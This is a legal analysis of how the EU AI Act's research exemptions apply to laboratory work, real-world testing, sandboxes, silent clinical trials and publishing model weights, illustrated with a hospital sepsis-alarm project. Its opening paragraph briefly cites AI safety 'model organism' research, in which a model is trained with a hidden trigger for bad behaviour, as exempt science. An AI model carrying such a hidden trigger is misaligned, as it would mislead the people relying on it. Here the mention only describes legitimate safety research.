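Pistillo draws two tests from this comparison, scale and purpose. Some AI safety research passes both. Researchers sometimes train a "model organism", a model with a deliberate fault such as a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, to see whether safety training removes the fault. They work in a closed setting and don't intend to sell the model. A model that Google DeepMind and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute developed to simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies also passes both tests. Getting more work out of each graphics processor, by contrast, counts as product-oriented because it helps a company build its next model.

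Pistillo is rightly cautious about the scale test. The Large Hadron Collider is plainly science, though about 3,000 people signed one of the papers announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson. In chemicals law, quantity is a rough measure of how much of a substance could reach people or the environment, but computing power is a poor measure of exposure to AI. A tiny model on a hospital ward can harm people, while a huge climate model in a closed computing centre harms nobody. The requirement of controlled conditions carries over to AI much better, because it concerns who is exposed to the risk.

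The purpose test also has a weakness, because findings about how neural networks work may end up in the next commercial model, and researchers often can't tell in advance which ones will. If any later commercial use counted, no AI company's work would qualify as scientific research. The test is workable only if it is based on what the team was trying to achieve when it built the tool.

### How the exemption arose

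The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no general exemption for research, but a recital said that the ban on manipulative AI should not stifle legitimate studies that followed ethical standards and did not expose people to harm. According to Wernick and Meding, the Commission had not reviewed how the Act would affect academic research. Several groups of scholars, including Smuha and colleagues in 2021 and Bogucki and colleagues in 2022, criticised the early drafts for lacking an exemption.

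The Council's negotiating position of December 2022 contained Article 2(6) in almost its present words, but mentioned only AI systems. The negotiators added AI models later, which probably explains why the final text refers to putting models into service even though the Act defines "putting into service" only for systems.

The legislative history supports both broad and narrow readings. Legislators were responding to complaints that they had forgotten researchers, so a reading that left ordinary university work unprotected would defeat the exemption's purpose. But they also chose the word "sole" rather than "main", which supports a narrower reading.

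### Competing interpretations

Alessandro Mantelero takes the most relaxed view. Wernick and Meding quote Mantelero as stating "that the AI Act is largely not applicable to research activities", and compare this to the Commission's assurance that the Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before release. There is a good case for this view, because much AI research concerns systems that would attract few duties under the Act anyway, and most of the rest stays in the laboratory, where one exemption or the other will usually cover it.

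Wernick and Meding reply that research now includes more than training and evaluating a model. Machine learning conferences encourage authors to publish their code and models, and many teams put a demonstration online. These activities may count as release. Mantelero's "largely" therefore holds for work inside the laboratory but is less reassuring for a team about to share its results.

Michèle Finck is more doubtful in *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption* (2025). Wernick and Meding cite the article for the view that the exemption is precarious in practice. Pistillo cites it for the point that the Act exempts AI made for scientific research, not every AI system used in research and development. There is no settled case law on the exemption yet. Courts may resolve the difficult cases over time, as they do with most vague legal terms, but a small laboratory without a lawyer has to decide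 now whether its work is covered.

Liane Colonna of Stockholm University raised a different worry in 2023, when the Act was still a draft. According to the summary in Aalborg University's *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), Colonna argued that legislators had failed to acknowledge the complexity of modern research, which involves many disciplines and a mix of public and private bodies. Colonna asks in her title whether the exemption is a mechanism for "regulatory arbitrage", arranging one's affairs to fall under the weakest rules. A company might describe a product as research for as long as possible to delay the cost of compliance.

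Companies have little reason to pass off commercial development as science, because Article 2(8) already leaves them free to develop products before release. Once they sell a product, the full duties apply, whatever they called the work before. An organisation would gain most from abusing the exemption after development, by using a finished system on real people for years and calling it a study. A hospital that did this with an unapproved diagnostic tool would save itself and the developer a great deal of work. The best protection is to apply "sole purpose" strictly whenever doctors, teachers or managers act on a system's results.

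Pistillo favours a narrow reading and relies mainly on the text. The words "specifically" and "sole" both limit the exemption, and under recital 25 any other AI system that may be used for research remains subject to the Act. Article 2(6) also requires both development and use for research. Pistillo acknowledges that a passage in recital 109 suggests that anyone who merely uses a general-purpose model for scientific research need not comply with the duties for such models, but the EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly held that a recital cannot override an article.

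The best objection to the narrow reading is based on how science is funded. Meszaros and colleagues note that some public funders insist on a company partner, even for work with no clear application, and often require researchers to share their findings with industry. If such conditions gave a project a second purpose, the funders' own terms would disqualify it from the exemption. This is a reason to define "purpose" carefully, but "sole" still does not mean "main". A project can have a purely scientific purpose if it must share its findings with everyone, including companies, but not if it plans to sell the model.

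### Laboratory tools and company partners

The easiest case is a system that a university develops to analyse cancer images and uses only in the laboratory. Meszaros and colleagues class it as exempt. It would lose the exemption if pathologists began using it for their patients. The case is harder if the researchers notice a tumour that the hospital missed. Medical ethics may oblige them to tell the patient's doctor, who would then order a proper examination. One such warning would hardly change the system's purpose, but a standing arrangement to send every suspicious image to the clinic probably would.

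A company's involvement doesn't by itself determine whether a project is exempt. Meszaros and colleagues suggest that whether an organisation is public or private may be some indication, but the decisive question is whether the activity is exclusively scientific. Wernick and Meding report that commentators have accepted that even work at a unit such as Google Health could, in some circumstances, fall under the scientific exemption. For example, a university project can still be exempt if a chip maker donates computing time and receives only the same published paper as everybody else. If the chip maker also gets an exclusive option to sell the model, the project has a commercial purpose from the day the contract is signed, even if the professor running it has no interest in money.

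### A commercial chatbot in the laboratory

A sociologist who uses a commercial chatbot to sort interview transcripts can't rely on the exemption in Article 2(6), because the developer didn't build the chatbot only for research. Meszaros and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a university that buys a lung cancer detector and uses it only in studies. In *Artificial intelligence applied to university research and Investigation*, the University of Girona warns its researchers that the exemption does not cover tools already on the market.

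The company that supplies the chatbot has the provider's duties. The university is a deployer, and since sorting transcripts is not a high-risk use, it has little to do under the Act beyond supporting AI literacy among its staff. Its obligations to the people interviewed are a more serious concern, because the GDPR applies to what they said.

Many laboratories build their own research system on top of a general-purpose model. Article 2(6) is ambiguous about this case. It refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo suggests that the "or" could mean only one of them has to be made for research. Another chapter of the same commentary takes a different view. The most practical solution is to judge the system and the model separately, as the Act does when it assigns duties. The laboratory's system would then be exempt, while the company behind the general-purpose model would keep its duties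 for the model.

EFPIA, the European pharmaceutical industry federation, maintains that most AI used in developing medicines would not be high-risk even without an exemption, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Inside Privacy's *EFPIA issues statement on application of the AI Act* gives the reason that these tools generally don't meet the criteria in Article 6. EFPIA has an interest in this conclusion, but the Act supports it for some tools. A program that proposes new molecules, for example, is neither a safety component of a listed product nor one of the uses in Annex III. Software that sets the dose for each patient in a trial could be high-risk, however, because it may itself be a medical device.

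### Research on banned practices

A system that qualifies under Article 2(6) falls outside the whole Act, so the ban on inferring emotions at work does not apply to it. In its 2025 guidelines on banned practices, the Commission accepts that the ban on manipulation does not apply to such systems either, and gives the example of research into how people respond to subliminal or deceptive stimuli from AI.

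Suppose researchers studying stress in call centres build software that reads emotions from faces and voices, and try it on paid volunteers who answer simulated calls in a laboratory. The software is exempt if the researchers have no purpose other than scientific research.

They then move to a real call centre and record its employees for two months, but only the researchers see the scores. Article 2(6) seems to cover this too. Unlike Article 2(8), it has no exclusion for testing in real-world conditions. A regulator could object that software still under test isn't in service yet, so only Article 2(8) could apply, and it doesn't exempt real-world testing. This objection is strong if the study is meant to find out whether the software works, but weaker if the software is an established research instrument and the study is about the employees' stress.

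If the employer receives individual employees' scores, the study also serves management, so it loses the exemption and falls under the ban, which carries the Act's highest fines. The researchers should therefore agree in writing, before they record anyone, that the employer will get only the published results. Even an exempt study must comply with data protection and employment law, and under recital 25, all research should follow recognised ethical standards.

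Wernick and Meding mention two works that come close to banned practices. One is Labeled Faces in the Wild, a widely used collection of face photographs from the web. The other is a 2021 paper by Michal Kosinski, who used face recognition to predict people's political views. A scientist who repeated such work today could rely on Article 2(6) if they used software written for the study. The exemption wouldn't cover using a commercial scraping tool to build a face recognition database, because the tool's maker didn't develop it specifically for research.

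### Training the sepsis model

The partners' agreement gives the company the right to develop a product from the results. The model therefore has a commercial purpose as well as a scientific one, and Article 2(6) does not apply. The exemption depends on the model's purpose rather than the motives of the people working on it, so it does not matter that the hospital's researchers care only about the science.

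Losing the exemption has no immediate effect on the training. Nobody has released the model or put it to use, so Article 2(8) keeps the training outside the AI Act. The loss matters later, because the partners can't defend any use of the finished system as purely scientific.

To solve the problem, the hospital and the company would have to change the plan, not just delete the clause about the product. They could run two separate projects, with the hospital training a model for its own research under its own protocol and the company training another for sale. They would then have to do much of the work twice, which few partners would accept for an exemption they don't yet need.

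### The guidelines the Commission promised

The Commission's AI Omnibus proposal of November 2025 left both research exemptions, Articles 2(6) and 2(8), unchanged. Stakeholders had asked how the exemptions work in practice, and the Commission promised to prepare guidance as a priority, mentioning pre-clinical research and the development of medicines and medical devices in particular.

In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the European Commission repeated its promise to clarify the research exemptions. The statement's date, 4 December 2025, is inferred from MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). The statement lists eleven sets of guidelines for 2026, but the research exemptions are not among them. A separate paragraph mentions the exemptions, again as a priority but without a date. On 30 January 2026, the Commission's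 website was still reporting the demand for clarification, in Interoperable Europe's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act through clear guidance* (2026).

The Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines for classifying high-risk systems on 19 May 2026 (William Fry, *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*). It published the transparency guidelines on 20 July (Eglovitch, 2026, *European Commission publishes guideline on transparency obligations under AI Act*), but does not appear to have published the guidance on the research exemptions by early December 2026.

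## The exemption for work before release, and testing on real people

The sepsis partners can't rely on the exemption for purely scientific AI, but they can still train their model without any duties under the AI Act. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. Other EU law, including the GDPR, still applies. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which has its own rules.

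While Article 2(6) exempts scientific tools even after they go into service, Article 2(8) exempts the work before that point, whatever its purpose. It therefore covers a company developing hiring software purely for profit as fully as it covers a university. If the company trains a version that rejects most women, the Act's duties still don't start until it sells the software or its own recruiters begin to use it.

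Wernick and Meding describe the exemption as relative freedom to experiment, provided the product complies with the Act when the company commercialises it. Developers have to start planning for compliance while they are still experimenting, which limits this freedom.

Article 2(8) also exempts laboratory work on systems that Article 5 bans. A developer may build software that reads office workers' emotions to find out how often it is wrong. The developer can't test it in a real office, because the bans still apply to real-world tests.

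The text does not address new versions of a product that is already on sale. The exemption should cover a new version until its release, while the duties for the old version continue. Otherwise a company's first sale would end the exemption for all later versions, and a competitor without a product would have more freedom to experiment. But a company that sends the new version to one in a hundred customers to compare results has released it to those customers.

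### Where the laboratory ends

Article 3(57) defines real-world testing as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose "outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment". The aim of such testing is to gather reliable data and check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Meszaros and colleagues point out that the Act does not define "real-world conditions".

Many cases are still clear. A team that runs an essay-marking system on last year's papers, after the pupils have received their grades, is testing in the laboratory. If a teacher sees the system's marks before grading this year's papers, the team is testing in the real world. A test is harder to classify when the developers work only in their office but their software agent can act on live websites.

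A real-world test does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service if it meets all the conditions in Article 57, for tests in a sandbox, or Article 60, for tests outside one. If it does not meet them, the test may be treated as the system's ordinary first use, and the team would then have all the provider's duties that apply at the time.

Article 60 applies only to high-risk systems. Real-world tests of other systems also fall outside the exemption in Article 2(8), but few duties apply to them. A university that tests a library chatbot on its students must make sure they know they are dealing with AI, but it does not need an authority's approval.

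### The rules for tests outside a sandbox

Under *Article 60*, a provider may test a high-risk system at any time before release, alone or with a future deployer such as a school or hospital. The provider must first write a plan that describes the test's objectives, method, place, participants, duration and monitoring. The market surveillance authority of the country where the test will take place must approve the plan.

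Where national law provides for tacit approval, the plan counts as approved if the authority does not answer within 30 days. Elsewhere the provider has to wait for an authorisation. Tacit approval spares developers long waits, but an understaffed authority could let a risky test go ahead without reading the plan. Article 60 leaves any existing requirement for ethical review in place. The provider must also register most tests in an EU database and have an establishment or a legal representative in the EU.

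A test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months. The provider can extend it by up to six more months by notifying the authority beforehand and explaining why. This is a short time to study an uncommon illness. Suppose the sepsis ward treats 1,100 patients in six months and 22 of them (2%) develop sepsis. If the alarm catches 19, it detects 86% of cases, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 97%. Including several wards from the start would be better than counting on an extension.

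Participants must give informed consent before they take part, under rules reproduced in *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions* on the legal website springlex. The provider must explain briefly and clearly what the test is for, what inconvenience it may cause, how it will run and how long it should last. It must also tell people that they can refuse or withdraw, and how to ask for the system's output about them to be reversed or disregarded. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage, and can ask for the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data. Withdrawing does not affect work already done.

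Consent is hard to obtain on a sepsis ward because some of the most important patients are confused or unconscious. Article 60 lets a "legally designated representative" withdraw a participant from a test, which suggests that a representative can also give consent. The only exception to the consent requirement is for law enforcement, where asking would make the test impossible, so medical emergencies are not exempt. The team therefore needs to approach patients or their representatives before anyone is seriously ill, and must be able to switch the alarm off for a single bed if a patient refuses.

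The Act defines the subject of a test as a person who "participates" in it, which could include the nurses as well as the patients. It would be sensible to ask both for their consent. A nurse's consent is free only if the nurse can move to another ward or ignore the system without consequences at work.

Staff with suitable training and authority must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's output. A warning on a screen meets the second condition only if doctors still decide on treatment, because nobody can reverse a dose of antibiotics. Staff also need to keep up their usual checks, because a patient can come to harm if they rely on the system and it fails to give a warning.

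The authority can inspect the test without notice. The provider must report serious incidents and immediately reduce the danger or, failing that, suspend or end the test. The provider is also liable under the ordinary liability rules for any damage the test causes, and consent does not remove that liability.

### What the AI Omnibus changed for medical devices

Article 60 originally covered only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and education. The AI Omnibus extended it to systems covered by the product laws in Section A of Annex I, which include the Medical Devices Regulation. Article 60 can therefore cover the sepsis alarm even if the alarm is high-risk only as a medical device.

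The European Union added Article 60a for the products in Section B, such as aircraft and, since the AI Omnibus, machinery. Member states may allow real-world tests of these products under national frameworks. The frameworks must include most of Article 60's safeguards, such as consent and oversight, but not the condition that output be reversible. This omission makes sense for moving machines, because a collision with a person can't be reversed.

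The existing rules on medical devices still apply after the extension. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, a systematic study that tests a device's safety or performance on people is a clinical investigation. If the company needs the results to get its device approved, it generally has to apply to the national authority, obtain an ethics committee's review and ask participants for consent. Unlike the AI Act, the regulation allows doctors to enrol an emergency patient before asking for consent, under strict conditions.

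Article 60 applies "without prejudice" to other EU or national law on testing such products. But a real-world test counts as putting into service unless it meets the conditions in Article 57 or 60, and Article 3(57) makes no exception for clinical investigations. Device makers who read "without prejudice" as leaving them free to follow the Medical Devices Regulation alone, as they did before July 2026, therefore risk having their test count as putting into service. It is safer to write one protocol that satisfies both laws and follows the stricter rule where they differ on consent. The Commission's new power to remove overlaps with product laws won't solve the problem, because it covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 but not Article 60.

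The timing is also unclear. The AI Omnibus left Article 60 at the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, but postponed Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, until August 2028 for products. A company could argue that its device is not yet high-risk in law, so Article 60 can't apply. But the extension to medical devices would then have no effect for two years, even though the legislators put it into force urgently. A team planning a test in 2027 should ask the authority for approval rather than rely on this argument.

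### Regulatory sandboxes

An AI regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a public authority supervises the development and testing of an innovative AI system for a limited time. The provider and the authority agree on a plan, which can include tests in real-world conditions. Every member state must have at least one sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, a later deadline than the Act originally set (Lewis Silkin, 2026). Member states may also set one up jointly.

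A sandbox is open to any provider that meets the selection criteria, and the authority must decide on an application within three months. Small companies take part free of charge, apart from exceptional costs. Universities and individual researchers can join as partners.

Participants receive advice on what the law requires of them. At the end, the authority writes a report on what they did and learned. Notified bodies must take this report "positively into account" when they assess the finished product. The report could save the sepsis company time, but it does not guarantee approval.

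Participants who follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined for breaching the AI Act. They also can't be fined under the GDPR if the data protection authority took an active part in supervising the project and gave guidance. The provider must still compensate others for any harm, and the authority can stop the test if it finds a serious risk that can't be reduced.

It is less clear whether people in a sandbox test have the same right to consent as those outside one. The consent rule in Article 61 applies to tests outside sandboxes. Inside them, Article 58(4) requires the authority and the participants to agree on appropriate safeguards. Since the AI Omnibus, the sandbox plan must also incorporate the real-world testing plan under Article 60, which suggests that the sandbox plan should cover consent. An authority would need a very good reason to let a hospital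 test a visible alarm on patients who had not agreed to it.

The Commission's AI Office may now run an EU-level sandbox too, but only for systems under its own supervision, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Medical devices are excluded, so the sepsis project would need a national sandbox.

### Reusing personal data in a sandbox

Article 59 allows participants to reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, such as patient records created for care. They may use the data only to develop, train and test an AI system in the sandbox, and only if all the following conditions are met.

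The system must serve a substantial public interest in one of five areas: public safety and health, the environment, energy, transport and critical infrastructure, or public administration and services. Health expressly includes detecting and treating disease, so the sepsis alarm qualifies. Both companies and public bodies can rely on Article 59, but software that predicts which patients will buy vitamins would not meet this condition.

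The data must also be necessary to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy or representative training data. If anonymised or synthetic data would be enough, Article 59 does not apply. The sepsis team could use invented patient records to check that its software runs, but it needs real ones to measure how often the alarm misses sepsis.

The provider must also keep the data in a separate, protected environment that it controls and that only authorised people can access. It must monitor for high risks to the people whose data it uses and be able to stop the processing. It may share the original data only as data protection law allows, and it may not share personal data created in the sandbox with anyone outside. This last rule could cause problems if the trained model itself contained personal data.

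The provider must delete the data on leaving the sandbox, or earlier if the retention period ends first. It keeps logs of the processing while it takes part, and includes a full description of the training and testing in its technical documentation. The authority publishes a short summary of the project, so patients can at least find out that the project exists.

The most restrictive condition for a hospital is that the processing must not lead to "measures or decisions affecting the data subjects". The team can train on the records of past patients, because the training doesn't affect their care. It can't use Article 59 to score current patients and show doctors the results, because the warnings are meant to affect those patients' treatment. The team needs another legal ground under the GDPR to do that.

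Article 59 also does not override any EU or national law that allows certain data to be used only for the purposes it lists. If a member state has such a law on hospital records and AI development is not on the list, joining a sandbox does not allow a team to use the records for that purpose. Article 59 is therefore most useful to a team that has a public health project and is not blocked by such a law, but can't find a suitable legal ground elsewhere in data protection law.

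### Simulations, split systems and tests abroad

Some tests are hard to classify as either laboratory or real-world testing. Meszaros and colleagues describe four hypothetical designs that developers might use to get around the rules. They think such attempts would probably break the Act.

If developers regularly update a simulation with small amounts of live data, whether it is still a simulation should depend on how they use the data. If they use today's admission figures only to make the number of invented patients more realistic, the system is still making predictions about people who don't exist. If they feed in a real patient's readings and the system scores that patient, they are testing it on a real person, even if everyone else in the simulation is invented.

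Another design splits one product across several systems. In the example, a company divides a diagnostic platform into three parts and applies for permission to test one of them, the image-preparation software, in a hospital. The two models that make the diagnosis stay in the laboratory. The preparation software looks harmless by itself, but the diagnostic models can benefit from the hospital test even though no one has approved them. An authority should treat the parts as one system if they work together on the same patients for the same purpose. In the sepsis case, the company could not avoid Article 60 by cleaning the monitor signals on the ward and calculating the risk on its own server.

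In a third design, a Belgian company trains a model and hires an Indian company to test it on patients in India. The Act applies to any system that affects people in the EU, so Meszaros and colleagues expect such strategies to fail. But if only Indian doctors use the output for Indian patients, nobody uses it in the EU and no patient there is affected, so Article 60 probably doesn't apply. Even so, before the Belgian company can sell the system in Europe, it has to show under Article 10 that its data suit European hospitals, and tests on patients in India may not be enough.

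The fourth design is the silent trial, which is also a common and respectable step in testing medical AI.

### The silent trial

In a silent trial, a system runs on live patient data but staff do not see its output. The sepsis team could connect its model to the ward's monitors for two months, store every risk score and later compare the scores with what happened to the patients. Before any nurse had to deal with a false warning, the team would learn how many the alarm would have given.

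Meszaros and colleagues argue that running a diagnostic system silently in a hospital may well count as testing in real-world conditions. The definition depends on whether the team is testing the system for its intended purpose, and a silent trial may still test the system's diagnoses. If so, the team needs approval, consent, oversight and a time limit. In their view, Article 2(8) exempts the trial only if it has some other purpose, such as checking the hardware, the data connection or the system's resistance to noise.

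The wording of Article 3(57) supports them. It does not require anyone to see the output or act on it. The ward is outside the laboratory, and the trial aims to gather reliable data on how well the system works. Live data also differ from stored records. On the ward, a blood result may arrive two hours late or a sensor may slip off, whereas the stored file may contain only the corrected values. The team runs a silent trial to see how the model performs under these real-world conditions.

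There is also a good case for the opposite view. Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose includes the "specific context and conditions of use". The alarm is meant to warn nurses and doctors. Because the score is hidden from them during the trial, the trial tests the model's predictions but not the alarm in its intended use.

Several conditions in Article 60 also make little sense for a silent trial. There is no need to reverse or disregard a prediction that no one on the ward has seen, and staff don't need instructions for a system that shows them nothing. These conditions suggest legislators had in mind tests that can change what happens to people.

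The comparison with stored records also counts against the stricter view. Suppose the hospital exports the day's readings at midnight and the team runs the model on them in its laboratory the next morning. The patients, data and scores could be the same as in a silent trial, and neither method affects the patients. It seems odd for the AI Act to require everyone's consent for the live version but not the delayed one. Requiring consent could also make the results worse, because the sickest patients are the least able to give it and would be missing from the data.

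A defender of the stricter view can reply that patients have an interest in knowing about experiments on their ward even if the experiments don't affect their care. This reply is especially persuasive for Meszaros and colleagues' example of a device that records conversations between patients and doctors and streams them to a developer. But the harm there comes from the recording, which the GDPR covers whether or not the AI Act applies. The sepsis model would use only readings that the ward takes anyway.

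On balance, the wording supports treating a silent trial as real-world testing when the nearly finished system runs on the ward and scores current patients. The purpose of the rules supports applying the exemption, but a team that relies on purpose against the wording takes a considerable risk. Meszaros and colleagues want official guidance to focus particularly on silent trials. That guidance could usefully exempt trials that collect no extra data and can't influence care.

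The hospital's planned ward test counts as testing in real-world conditions, because nurses and doctors see the warnings and can act on them. The partners therefore need an approved plan and the participants' consent, as well as whatever the law on medical devices requires. They can do much of the preparation in the laboratory under Article 2(8) by running the model on records exported a day or more after the event. If they still want a silent phase on the ward, they should include it in the same plan. The silent weeks would then count towards the six months, so a two-month silent phase would leave four months for the visible test unless the partners extend the six-month period.

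## Publishing models, code and demos

After the ward test, the sepsis team wants to publish a paper and put the model's weights and code online. Many machine learning researchers upload code to GitHub or trained weights to Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, and some add a demo, a web page where visitors can try the system. The exemption for work before release ends when somebody places a system or a general-purpose model on the market. If uploading counts as placing on the market, a doctoral student who shares work in the usual scientific way could take on a manufacturer's duties.

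Wernick and Meding argue that this can happen. Their paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference whose ethics rules require compliance with the AI Act, so researchers who publish there need to know whether the Act applies to their work even if no authority contacts them. The problem arises only for work that the Act regulates, chiefly banned practices, high-risk systems and general-purpose models. It does not arise, for example, when an astronomer uploads a model that sorts galaxies by shape.

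### The argument that publishing is release

The argument runs as follows:

1. A provider's duties begin when it places a system or general-purpose model on the market, which means first supplying it in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity".
2. Supply can count even if it is free.
3. "Commercial activity" is broad enough to include the professional work of a university.
4. Neither research exemption covers the release. Article 2(8) ends at that point, and Article 2(6) mentions putting into service but not placing on the market.

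Publishing a regulated system may therefore trigger the duties, even if all the work before publication was exempt.

The first two steps are sound. Article 3(10) includes supply "free of charge", and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the first upload of such a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market. The provider is whoever developed and uploaded the model, not the website that hosts it. For a model built by a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator. But Article 3(10) still requires the supply to be part of a commercial activity, so the argument depends on its last two steps.

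### What counts as commercial activity

Wernick and Meding think the term covers professional activity in general. They point out that EU product law is usually about health and safety, whereas the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. Providers can be public authorities, and many high-risk uses, such as border control, are state functions. The Act would lose much of its purpose if it excluded public bodies because they aren't businesses. It also exempts people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, but not people who provide one.

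A welfare office that uses its own fraud detector, or a ministry that supplies a system directly to a border agency, is already a provider because it puts the system into service, which weakens the point about public bodies. A narrow reading of "commercial" would mainly exclude non-commercial supply to the general public, such as a university's upload, and an employer who used the downloaded system to select staff would still have duties. Hobbyists who upload a system may need no exception, because their activity isn't commercial.

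The European Commission's *'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules* (2022) is the usual aid to interpretation. It isn't legally binding, but the accountancy body ICAEW, in *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), calls it key to understanding those rules. Wernick and Meding write that supply is commercial under the Blue Guide if it takes place in a business-related context. Whether it does depends on how regular the supply is, what the product is, who supplies it and with what intentions. A non-profit organisation can act commercially, but occasional supply by charities or hobbyists doesn't count as commercial.

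A doctoral student who uploads one set of weights with a paper resembles the charity more than a business. A university institute that releases a new version every few months and sells support contracts probably acts commercially, even if it makes no profit. So does a technology company that gives away weights to attract developers to its paid products. A university that uploads a model while its technology transfer office looks for a buyer is harder to classify, because the upload also advertises the model.

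Two other EU laws from 2024 support the narrower reading. The Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Under a recital of the Cyber Resilience Act, supplying such software isn't commercial if its makers don't monetise it. Neither law determines what the AI Act means, but the same institutions adopted all three within five months. They would probably have said so if they had wanted "commercial" to mean "professional" in only one of them.

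A footnote in the Commission's guidelines also suggests that the Commission does not regard every university upload as commercial. In it, the Commission explains that it disregarded some small models when it set its computing threshold, because academic groups and research non-profits had trained them only for research. It considered them unrepresentative of the models that the Act should cover. The footnote is not an exemption. Recital 109 similarly excludes people who develop models for scientific research from the duties for general-purpose models, and a recital can help to choose between two meanings of an unclear term.

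An ordinary academic upload is therefore probably not a commercial activity. Wernick and Meding's warning is much more convincing for projects with a company partner, where both the supplier and its intentions may be commercial.

### The gap in the scientific exemption

The wording of Article 2(6) allows a broader reading than Wernick and Meding's. Article 2(8) exempts an "activity", whereas Article 2(6) excludes the systems and models themselves from the Act. Suppose education researchers upload the essay-scoring software from their own studies for colleagues elsewhere. If the software already meets the conditions of Article 2(6), then on this reading none of the Act applies to it, including the rules on placing on the market.

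Meszaros and colleagues also treat a system "placed on the market solely for research" as exempt, though they don't discuss the missing words. Their reading avoids an odd result. Without it, the researchers would be exempt if they gave the software directly to ten other universities, since they would be putting it into service for research, but not if they posted it on a website for the same universities.

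This reading doesn't settle the case of a team that trains a model for a paper and uploads it at once, without ever putting it into service. Anyone can also access a public upload, so a page that invites schools to try the software undermines the claim that research is its sole purpose. Meszaros and colleagues themselves worry about non-profit projects that share models for disease prediction or disaster response with governments and charities. If that sharing counts as real-world use, the researchers could face the full duties even without commercial intent.

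*Legal Matters in Research Software* (2025) takes a more relaxed view, stating that the Act regulates products and services on the European market or on their way to it, and "not the AI models developed for research". However, the passage relies on Article 2(6), which does not settle the point in dispute.

### Freedom of science and finished products

Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research. Courts interpret unclear terms in EU law in line with the Charter, and "commercial activity" is unclear, so the Charter favours the meaning that leaves scientists free to publish. Wernick and Meding are right that the Charter doesn't add an unwritten exemption to the Act. One could argue that, because of the Charter, the Act doesn't apply to academic publishing unless it expressly mentions it, but they reply that the legislators dealt with freedom of science by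 writing the exemptions, which fit AI research badly.

Other researchers often can't check a result without the model's weights, which is a reason to count uploading them as part of research. Wernick and Meding quote a dictionary that defines research as "systematic investigation or inquiry". A scientist can do that without uploading anything, so one could argue that uploading isn't part of research, but a dictionary definition is weak support for that conclusion.

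A research prototype can also fall under the Act before it is a finished product, because the Act's definition of placing on the market doesn't mention finished products. A company can't avoid the Act by calling its hiring software a beta version. Wernick and Meding respond differently to the argument that product safety law covers only finished products. They say it may be impossible to tell when an AI system is finished, because it can go on adapting after release. That response is weaker, because phones receive updates for years and are still finished products when shops sell them. A prototype's developer has a better argument if the prototype has no high-risk purpose.

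Some people would welcome a law that covered publication, because certain research systems are dangerous if misused. Wernick and Meding agree that scientific freedom has limits, but they object that the Act's duties suit manufacturers and would not single out the dangerous releases.

### Code, weights and demos

Training code on its own raises hardly any questions under the AI Act, since it can't predict anything until someone trains a model with it. Publishing a demo is riskier than publishing code or weights because its interface makes it a system, while weights alone are only a model. Wernick and Meding warn that uploading a model to certain repositories could also turn it into a system. For example, a hosting site may add a box to the model's page where visitors can enter data and see a prediction. Researchers who want to publish only a model should switch such features off.

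The Act may apply to a demo even if the researchers have no commercial aims. For example, a dermatology group might put up a web page that rates photographs of moles. If the page is offered to doctors for use on their patients, the group may be supplying a system directly to deployers, which the Act calls "putting into service". If the group also collects the results to measure how well the system works, it may be running an unapproved test in real-world conditions. A demo that runs only on a fixed set of sample photographs largely avoids both problems and shows readers of the paper nearly as much.

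### What an open-source licence changes

Under Article 2(12), in the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, the Act does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The Act still applies to such systems if they are placed on the market or put into service as high-risk, or if they are covered by the bans in Article 5 or the transparency duties in Article 50. Because these are the systems with substantial duties, Article 2(12) relieves the rest of little more than the duty to support AI literacy.

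The open-source exemption rightly excludes high-risk systems, because an open licence lets people inspect a system but doesn't make it more accurate. A free hiring tool that rejects older applicants harms them as much as an expensive one. The Act's bans, including the new one on intimate images made without consent, apply to open-source systems for the same reason.

The exemptions for openly released general-purpose models are more useful. Under Articles 53(2) and 54(6), providers of these models don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or information for companies that build on the model, and providers based outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative in the EU. All these providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content because, as the Commission explains, an open release may reveal little about the data or about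 compliance with copyright law.

Providers of models with systemic risk get none of this relief. The Act relaxes some documentation duties because publishing the weights gives outsiders information, but publishing them doesn't replace safety testing. It can even make a dangerous model harder to control, since nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, including its capabilities and limitations. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The guidelines assess common terms as follows:

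| Term | Effect on the relief |
|---|---|
| Credit the authors, or share modified versions on the same terms | Allowed |
| Verify users for safety or security, without unfair discrimination | Allowed |
| Forbid specific uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights | Allowed if proportionate and objective |
| Research or non-commercial use only | Relief lost |
| No redistribution | Relief lost |
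| Extra licence above a certain number of users | Relief lost |
| Free for academics, paid for companies | Relief lost |

Requiring personal data in exchange for access also counts as monetisation, unless the data serve only the model's security and bring no financial gain. Many laboratories ask for a name and an institution before a download. They can do this to keep out malicious users, but not to build a mailing list or, on a strict reading of the guidelines, to show a funder who has downloaded the model.

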